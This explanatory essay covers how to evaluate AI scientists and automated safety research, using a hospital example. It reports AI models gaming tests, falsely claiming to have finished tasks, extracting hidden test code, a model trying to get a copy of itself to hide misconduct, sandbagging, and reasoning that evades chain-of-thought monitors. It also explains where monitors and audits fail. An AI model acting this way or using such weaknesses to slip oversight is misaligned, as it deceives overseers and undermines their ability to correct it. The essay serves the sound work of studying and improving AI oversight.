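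Testing reviewers on the AI scientist's own errors would be more informative. The hospital group could give the model questions whose answers other laboratories have found but not yet published, and have its specialists judge the model's accounts without seeing those answers. Once the findings were published, the group could count how many wrong accounts its specialists had accepted. Studies published after the model's training data ended would also work if the model had no web access and the specialists had not read them. But this test covers only questions that people have answered, and the model may make different errors on harder ones.

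A capable AI system could also plant errors that it expects reviewers to miss, which makes the test harder than one using errors chosen by people. But if that system has a hidden goal, it might plant only errors it expects reviewers to find. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which an organisation tests whether its oversight would catch an AI system ordered to sabotage research.

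Tests of this kind on safety researchers are at an early stage. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving researchers faulty AI outputs without warning to see whether they notice, but its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

A false-pass rate can also go out of date when the model improves. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, many people who rejected a wrong answer had gotten the chatbot to contradict itself. A more consistent model would contradict itself less, even if it was just as wrong. Further training may also make a model's errors more convincing, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Critics may improve too, and Elasky and colleagues found that debate lowered the rate for some pairs of models. The group should therefore repeat its measurement whenever it changes the AI scientist or the AI reviewers.

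### Asking people to explain the work

All these tests depend on reviewers reading the work closely, which they may stop doing as the volume grows. Bodkin and colleagues studied proposed code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median increase in code submitted by regular contributors was 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

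This is indirect evidence of declining attention. AI-written code may be longer or need fewer comments, and people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use. Private laboratories may also work differently, but there are similar reports from inside them. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

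In response, they propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for AI-made work must explain it without AI help. An audit would work as follows:

1. Independent auditors select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study its records before they tell the team.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to cram.
3. For up to about ninety minutes, the team explains the design, what the code does, how the work proceeded, what it found and how they analysed the results. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer.
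4. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person must be able to answer on each important point, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does.
5. After a failure, the organisation pauses work on that contribution and any release that depends on it until the team can show that it understands. Repeated failures have wider consequences, such as suspending the unit's authority to release systems.

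The same arithmetic applies to random audits as to planted errors. If teams would fail 25% of audits, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail 5%, reaching that 99% chance takes 90 audits.

Some evidence suggests that audits could also reduce automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. But nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a leading laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They admit that if the pilot found few gaps, they would not know whether the staff understood their work or the audits had failed to detect what they didn't understand.

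An outside immunologist might ask the hospital group to explain, without the model's help, why steroids can't account for the link between the bacterium and the flares. If nobody could, the group would have accepted the claim because the model made it, and should pause any work that depends on it. A good explanation would not prove the claim, since nineteenth-century physicists could have explained the aether well, though it doesn't exist. A team could also fail an audit on a correct result, such as a proof that a computer has checked but nobody fully understands. The hospital group has no computer check of its claim, so it has more reason to insist that someone understands the argument.

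## Inferring the system's goals from its behaviour and internals

If the hospital group's specialists became good enough at checking to catch every error, they would know that the model gives right answers where they can check, but not what it does elsewhere. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a paper, and evaluating the process that produced it, such as an AI system. If evaluators can't judge an output directly, they have to study how the system behaves on tasks they can judge and infer how it probably behaves on the others.

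### Two goals with the same record

The model's goal might be to find the truth or to satisfy the immunologist who reviews its work. Suppose the group sets it four tasks, and the immunologist can check the answers to all but the last. She already believes that the bacterium causes the flares. Assume that the records, read correctly, point to severe illness instead.

| Task | Answer if the goal is truth | Answer if the goal is to satisfy the reviewer |
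|---|---|---|
| Count the carriers who flared after an infection | 83 | 83 |
| Find the paper that first described the fat | The right paper | The right paper |
| Fix the double counting in the program | Fixed | Fixed |
| Say what causes the flares | Severe illness | The bacterium |

A model has to be right to satisfy a reviewer who can check its answers, so the goal of being right and the goal of satisfying the reviewer lead to the same answers on the checkable tasks. If the group starts with even odds between the two goals, it will still have even odds after 3,000 such tasks. The goals lead to different answers to the question about the cause, but the immunologist would need to know the correct answer already to tell which goal the model is pursuing, and all she can see is that she agrees with its conclusion.

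A research group can test whether a model seeks truth or approval by asking about something on which the reviewer is wrong and a colleague knows it. Suppose the model has data showing that a drug doesn't prevent flares. The statistician has seen the data, but the immunologist hasn't and tells the model she is sure the drug works. If a truth-seeking model would agree with her 10% of the time and an approval-seeking one 80% of the time, a single agreement multiplies the odds that the model is approval-seeking rather than truth-seeking by eight. But contradicting her wouldn't establish that the model seeks truth. A model would also contradict her if it aimed to satisfy whoever grades it in the end and suspected that the statistician was watching, or if it aimed to control the laboratory's robots and needed the group's trust to do so.

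### Eliciting latent knowledge

Developers have the same difficulty in training, because they can only reward answers that somebody can grade. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate it with an imaginary vault where an AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. The system then searches for actions whose forecast video people would rate highly.

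Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. The predictor can forecast the video correctly in these cases only if its calculations take the tampering into account, even though the video gives no sign of it. The problem is how to make the system report this latent knowledge. If it did, the owners could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked or what the system was trying to do.

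An obvious method is to add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on simple cases that they fully understand and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it in human terms.
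- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 cases, the direct translator loses marks on those 50 and the human simulator loses none.

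If the hospital's immunologist asked whether severe illness could explain the flares, a direct translator would report what the model had worked out from the records, while a human simulator would report what she was likely to conclude from the ten pages. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines someone asking a human simulator for an important superintelligent insight. It answers that the questioner's outgroup causes all problems, because that is what the questioner is most likely to believe.

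Training may not produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already has to understand the situation. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any training method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They considered ways to make training prefer the direct translator when both reporters fit the data, and argue that none of those they considered is sufficient. Their argument gives evaluators a reason not to treat accurate answers to easy questions as proof of honest answers to hard ones.

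### Four tests of what a system is aiming at

Evaluators can learn more by changing the conditions and seeing how the results change. The table lists what we would expect to happen under each of the four explanations of a bad result.

| Change | Lack of ability | Hallucination | Aiming for approval | A different goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that nobody will check the work | Same error rate | Same error rate | More errors | More errors, in a direction that serves the goal |
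| Give credit for admitting failure | More admissions, if the system can tell that it failed | Fewer invented details | Many more admissions | False claims continue where they serve the goal |
| Set an impossible task | An unsuccessful attempt | Invented details that vary between runs | A result made to pass the check | Faking only if it serves the goal |
| Change what the score rewards | Little change | Little change | The conclusion follows the score | The conclusion keeps serving the goal |

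The group could give the model a set of similar analyses and, for a random half, tell it that a statistician will rerun them. The statistician would then secretly rerun them all. If the model made errors in 20% of the analyses it was told would be rerun and 30% of the others, the group would need about 290 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More errors in the others would show that the model's care depends on whether it expects to be checked. That could be harmless, because people also spend less time on work that nobody will use. Equal error rates would not show that the model is honest, since it may not have believed what the group told it.

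Evaluators can test whether the usual scoring encourages false claims by offering the model credit for admitting failure. If the false claims mostly stop, the model could detect its failures and was responding to the score. If they continue, the model may be unable to detect its failures, or its training may outweigh the instructions' promise of credit. Evaluators should include questions they know the model can answer, because otherwise it could earn full credit by always giving up.

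Impossible tasks are especially useful with a superhuman system because evaluators don't need to know the right answer. The group could delete the infection dates from the records and ask the model how many days passed between infection and flare. Any claim to have measured that number would be false. To rule out an honest oversight, the group could separately ask the model whether the records contain those dates. Even clear cheating on this task would not show that the model cheats when it can succeed honestly.

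The group could ask the model about the cause of the flares several times, promising in some runs to reward novelty and in others to reward finding faults in existing theories. A truth-seeking model might present its work differently each time but should reach the same conclusion. If the conclusion changes with the promised reward, the model is probably seeking approval. A stable conclusion is harder to interpret, because a model with a hidden goal might also stick to one answer. Changing the reward in training would be a stronger test than changing the instructions, but only the developer can do that.

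### How often current models cheat

Anthropic has tested how often several models try to cheat on impossible coding tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried 45% of the time. Anthropic also ran the test with an instruction against cheating, according to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) The rates below come from two summaries of Anthropic's results, Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* and hugobowne's *Reward Hacking*.

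| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per condition. If there were 40, the true default rate for Opus 4.7 could plausibly be between about 31% and 60%. The instruction's effect would be a difference of three attempts for Opus 4.6, which could easily be chance, and 13 for Opus 4.7, which is unlikely to be chance.

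Opus 4.7 cheats much less when told not to, so it can evidently tell cheating from solving the problem, and lack of ability can't explain most of its cheating. This is consistent with a model that aims to pass the tests by default, but it is weak evidence for or against hidden goals. A one-line instruction is also an unreliable safeguard. According to hugobowne, Opus 4.6's cheating rose from 24.0% to 31.6% after the same kind of instruction on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen.

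Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. This is a different fault from cheating, so the 29% is not comparable with Opus 4.7's 45%. A model can cheat on a test and admit it, or fail without cheating and then claim success. If all the samples came from one task, as the wording suggests, the rate on other tasks could be quite different.

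Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a system can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests.

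METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. When a model cheats on a task, evaluators don't learn whether it could have completed the task honestly, so the estimate depends on how they count the cheating.

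Tests designed to provoke cheating don't show how often it happens in ordinary work. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the model continue partly finished coding sessions by OpenAI staff. An AI monitor rated any misbehaviour in the continuations from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways, such as acting as though existing work was its own or ignoring limits on what it could change. Misbehaviour rated 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and the monitor never gave a 4. Even at that rate, a million cases would include about 100 rated 3.

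The monitor also gives false passes. On 21 real sessions that OpenAI had rated 3, it gave a rating of 3 or higher in 97.6% of checks. To test how the monitor would handle a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions. Without the category, the monitor rated 95% of the serious cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3 or higher. Human reviewers mainly read sessions rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed most cases of a kind nobody had anticipated. OpenAI said it was developing ways to send unusual low-rated cases to reviewers.

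Newer models have not become steadily more or less aligned. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the September 2026 model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties.

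### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Most of these tests look for a fault evaluators have already thought of. An alignment audit is a broader search for unintended behaviour. In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether such a search could succeed by giving a model a reward-hacking objective and training it to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model with auditing tools, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

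Marks and colleagues also introduced the technique of having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when it speaks as an assistant may reveal it in another role. Having the model continue plain text outside a conversation can have the same effect.

Three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. A team also can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, using the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was to write the expected test results into programs for impossible problems and present those programs as complete solutions. Another was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behave normally with everyone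 else.

The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, either with example conversations or with invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

Agents that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another AI system to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly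 not to confess. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

An audit that finds nothing may therefore provide little reassurance. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden goal, and their audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5% if the audit finds 58% of hidden goals, but only to 8% if it finds 22%.

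Real audits may be harder or easier than these. The agents knew a behaviour had been planted, and they could still succeed if they were wrong nine times out of ten. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training may leave clearer traces than a goal that emerges gradually. But a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might use the tools better. Models may also underperform deliberately, and in an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify the models that did.

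### What internal measurements add

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. Researchers can interpret activations in several ways. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into patterns, many of which people can label with a topic. A steering vector is a pattern, such as the difference between the activations for honest and dishonest answers, that researchers add to the model's activations to see how the output changes. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words.

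Tools that read a model's activations can give an investigator useful leads. Some of the 56 models had a hidden bias against AI regulation. For one of these models, agents identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But agents with the best tools for varying the prompt, which don't need access to the activations, identified it in 15 of 16.

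The overall results were weaker. On the easiest type of model, tools that used internal measurements raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools did slightly worse than plain chat. Steering towards honesty lowered success to 22.3% overall, partly because steered models often falsely admitted to faults, which misled the agents.

Agents also failed to interpret good evidence. In a model that faked its solutions to impossible problems, the sparse autoencoder found patterns related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against such evidence is easier than thinking of the right one.

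The problem of the two reporters also affects internal measurements. Suppose researchers find a pattern that appears whenever the model makes a true statement. They can only confirm this on statements whose truth they know, and on most of those, a pattern that tracks what people believe would look the same. Testing facts that most people get wrong would distinguish truth from common belief, but not from expert belief, and that distinction matters when the experts may be wrong.

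The hospital group probably couldn't make these measurements itself, because companies that sell access to a model often keep its activations private. It would have to rely on the developer or an outside auditor with the necessary access.

### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the hospital's model wrote that the reviewer would never check the steroid records and then left those patients out, the group would have much better evidence than the omission alone provides. A program called a monitor can search the reasoning for such passages. In its GPT-5.5 tests, OpenAI found that monitors given the chain of thought were substantially more informative than those given only actions and final answers.

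OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean², the share of bad cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

A model's written reasoning is informative only if it includes the reasoning that matters. If developers punish suspicious passages in training, a model may learn to leave them out and keep the behaviour. METR lists OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought among the company's good safety practices. Even without such training, some reasoning may never appear in the text. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern, among others, about Anthropic's assessment of that model.

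In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes an explanation that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI tested this in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it gave the model a reason to evade the monitor.

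As a result, innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of good conduct. Suppose a monitor that read an earlier model's reasoning caught 90% of its misbehaviour and never raised false alarms. Finding nothing would then cut the odds of misbehaviour tenfold. If the monitor caught only 60%, finding nothing would cut them by a factor of 2.5.

OpenAI says the evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade them. It found no sign that the model hid messages in text that looked unrelated, and thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a monitor might still catch a long deception about the cause of a disease but miss a small choice, such as which patients to leave out.

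Future models may put less of their reasoning into words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so lets a model do more of its calculation without writing anything down. The experts feared that other companies would take the design further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not claim that Astra's own reasoning was necessarily harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning readable.

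### When the model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens most of the evidence so far. Suppose a model would cheat on 10% of real tasks but never cheats when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see it cheat on only 2% of all tests. Tests could also overstate cheating if a model cheats more in them because it thinks nothing there has real consequences.

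A model's chain of thought sometimes mentions that it may be in a test, and developers count how often this happens, but the count can be misleading. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but could often recognise them without mentioning it. In his review of Claude Opus 4.8, he reports that it mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 did. A second measure suggested the opposite, though Anthropic seemed confident that this measure was wrong. Evaluators therefore don't know how much evaluation awareness there is, so they can't easily correct measured cheating rates for it.

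Tests based on real work are harder to recognise. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue its staff's coding sessions, another program simulated the responses of real systems so that the model couldn't change them. GPT-5.4 then compared simulated sessions with the originals and picked the original only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is good evidence that the simulation was realistic, though a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

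Even a fall in detected misbehaviour is ambiguous. If incidents drop from 90 to 9 per million tasks, the model may misbehave a tenth as often, or the monitor may catch 9% of cases where it used to catch 90%. METR argued in June that GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misconduct was in one way reassuring, because OpenAI had been able to detect it and would probably detect worse tendencies too. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. One incident that OpenAI reported to METR involved an attempt to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misconduct. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, though METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

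OpenAI's results for Astra are ambiguous in this way because the company reported both fewer violations and reasoning that is harder to monitor. Astra may well be better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. To support that conclusion, evaluators would need to plant known misconduct in Astra's work, as they would plant errors in a paper, and show that their monitors catch it as often as before.

The hospital group could make its own tests harder to recognise by hiding them among ordinary requests and using real records. If it also secretly checked a random share of all the model's work, a model that behaves well only when someone might be checking would have to behave well nearly all the time. This would make the work more reliable without revealing the model's goal, but the protection would fail on any task the model identified as impossible to check.

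## Combining the evidence into a decision

Suppose the hospital group has run ten studies of its model's goal, such as setting impossible tasks and offering credit for admitting failure, and all ten results were favourable. Each study has a 0.9 probability of a favourable result if the model has the intended goal and 0.3 if it has a different one, so each favourable result multiplies the odds of the intended goal by 3. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A group that began with even odds would put the chance of a different goal at about 1 in 59,000.

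But all ten studies assume that the model can't tell a test from real work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and that each study then comes out favourable with probability 0.9 whatever the model's goal. The probability of ten favourable results is:

- 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, if the model has the intended goal, because the assumption makes no difference in that case;
- 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0349, if the model has a different goal.

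Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 10, so the ten studies together favour the intended goal by only 10 to 1, and the chance of a different goal is about 1 in 11. Almost all of the second figure comes from the 10% chance that none of the studies could tell the two goals apart.

More studies of the same kind would barely help. If *q* is the chance that the shared assumption is false, *n* favourable studies multiply the odds by 1/(*q* + (1 − *q*)/3ⁿ), which can never exceed 1/*q*. With *q* at 10%, one study multiplies the odds by 2.5, two by 5 and four by 9. An eleventh would raise the multiplier from 9.998 to 9.9995.

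The group would learn much more from a study that could fail for a different reason. For example, it could secretly rerun a random share of the model's ordinary work. This study would depend on the statistician's ability to spot errors, but not on the model mistaking a test for real work. If it has an independent 10% chance of being uninformative, a favourable result multiplies the odds by 2.5, from 10:1 to 25:1. If the group had divided its original ten studies into five pairs, each pair relying on a different assumption, they would have favoured the intended goal by 5⁵:1, or 3,125:1. The group can also test the shared assumption directly. If this reduces the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 2%, the ceiling rises from 10:1 to 50:1.

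Evidence can even become weaker as it accumulates. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In 1% of line-ups, a biased procedure leads witnesses to pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. After the first few, each further witness who picks the suspect makes it more likely that the line-up was biased, and the probability of guilt falls back towards 50%.

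A perfect record in safety tests could be a sign that the model recognises the tests. Suppose a well-intentioned model passes each test 90% of the time because it sometimes makes mistakes, while a model that recognises the tests passes 99% of them. Fifty passes in a row would be about 117 times as likely from the second model as from the first. Evaluators should estimate how often a well-intentioned model would fail their tests before they treat a clean record as reassuring.

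### How much AI systems share their mistakes

Tests with known answers suggest that asking several AI systems gives evaluators less independent evidence than they might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but evaluators could not tell from the vote which one.

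*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters removes only about 15% of the variance in their errors if those errors correlate at 0.77, compared with about 53% at a correlation of 0.2. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because unforeseeable events push every forecaster's error in the same direction.

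Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so evaluators who choose better critics may get less independent ones. Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, however, because they present every model with the same tempting wrong answers.

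### AI systems that assess their successors

The hardest case is a developer that uses AI systems to research the safety of their successors. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, current AI agents and human researchers study the next agent and combine many pieces of evidence into an overall safety assessment, which is a single estimate of the probability that the agent is not scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess the one after it.

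The assessment has to show that the risk is low and be calibrated, so that about 1% of the agents given a 1% risk turn out to be scheming. If each assessment has a 2% chance of wrongly passing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such failure in ten generations is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A scheming agent could also sabotage the research on its successors, so one failure could affect later generations.

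Bowkis and colleagues argue that such a programme could fail even if none of its agents is scheming. Researchers can't directly measure how an advanced system would behave when it could do serious harm, since they can't safely give it the opportunity. Instead, they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and have to judge how much the results reveal about that behaviour. They then have to combine many uncertain results, which may all be wrong for the same reason.

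Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of how language models adopt personas. If that theory is wrong, the agent is much more likely to be scheming than ten independent papers would suggest, even if each paper is correct up to its stated uncertainty. The papers might also have been written by agents with the same training data, or approved by reviewers with the same biases. Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than human errors, but that is a separate problem, and the papers' evidence could still be correlated even if reviewers found every error in each paper.

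Connections between papers can also change suddenly. If many papers assume the next agent cannot manipulate its own training, and the agent then learns to do so, all those papers would fail together. Researchers could reduce the problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent chose them, the developer would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping how the pieces of evidence depend on one another, as some safety engineers do. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. Neither suggestion would reveal an assumption that nobody had noticed. Existing forms of debate don't solve the problem either, because they aren't designed to combine uncertain answers that may be wrong for the same reason.

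Trial and error can't safely correct a wrong assessment, because the developer might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. Carlsmith contrasts this with research on making AI more capable, where a mistake might ruin a training run but the researchers can try again. Limited releases with close monitoring would still expose a system that misbehaves in small ways, but not one that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious harm.

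A low risk estimate must also account for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard assuming that its main argument is correct. Suppose an assessment puts the chance of scheming at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of scheming if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand. *Probing the Improbable* applied this reasoning to particle-physics experiments, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that the upper limit on the Large Hadron Collider's risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed. A developer that wants to lower its estimate further should therefore focus on finding flaws in the argument rather than on refining the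 probability the argument produces.

### Automated research on ten known failures

There is also encouraging evidence from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. In the study, AI agents tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the scores to choose what to try next.

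The agents worked to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, closes half the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%.

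The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, with 82% for deception. On all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to larger models, and most also held in open-ended conversations where another AI system invented new situations to provoke the behaviour. So the agents had not simply learned to pass particular tests, but they were far from eliminating most of the behaviours.

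The winning methods seem to have made models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but on the instruction-following test this check could detect only falls of roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, though each fall was within its margin of uncertainty. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten independent falls would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times. But the ten methods used only five base models, so one base model scoring high by luck before training could account for two or three of the falls. Five independent falls would still have only a 1 in 32 chance of occurring, so a real loss is the more likely explanation.

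For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people for ideas on seven of the ten behaviours. Each had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the researchers then implemented and scored the 30 ideas they received. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

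The comparison favored the agents, because the people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues read the result as support for having people choose the benchmarks and agents search for methods, not as a direct comparison. That reading is reasonable, because agents that cost about $4 an hour can try far more methods than people paid $150 an hour, even if the agents' individual ideas are no better.

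Anthropic's agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the 39 became a winning method. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cheating, and it may not recognise its own cheating.

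The study barely addresses the difficulty at the centre of Bowkis and colleagues' argument. Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that public benchmarks already measure, so that a score rather than a person's judgement would determine whether a method worked. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. None of the agents had to decide which dangers to test for, whether a benchmark predicts conduct in real use, or what a hundred related results jointly imply about a new system. The agents' success makes it more plausible that AI can do a large part of safety research, but it doesn't yet justify handing the final assessment over to AI.

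### Using checkable research to reach the rest

Carlsmith suggests how developers could move from research they can check to research that is harder to check. He divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number, as in Anthropic's study. Ordinary science needs more judgement, but people can test that judgement with experiments and mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall safety strategy, people mostly have to rely on thinking and argument, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. He expects AI systems to automate much of the experimental safety research first, and argues that developers could then use that research to improve how they evaluate conceptual work.

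Researchers could run sandwiching experiments on real science. They would keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then test which oversight methods let physicists from other fields reproduce those results with the system's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments. With automated researchers, a developer could run thousands of such experiments.

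The same approach could test whether good conduct extends to harder tasks. If people can grade problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a system on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. Success at level 2 is some evidence that it will also succeed at level 3. Carlsmith says this doesn't work on a system that is deliberately manipulating the evidence, so researchers would also need ways to detect scheming.

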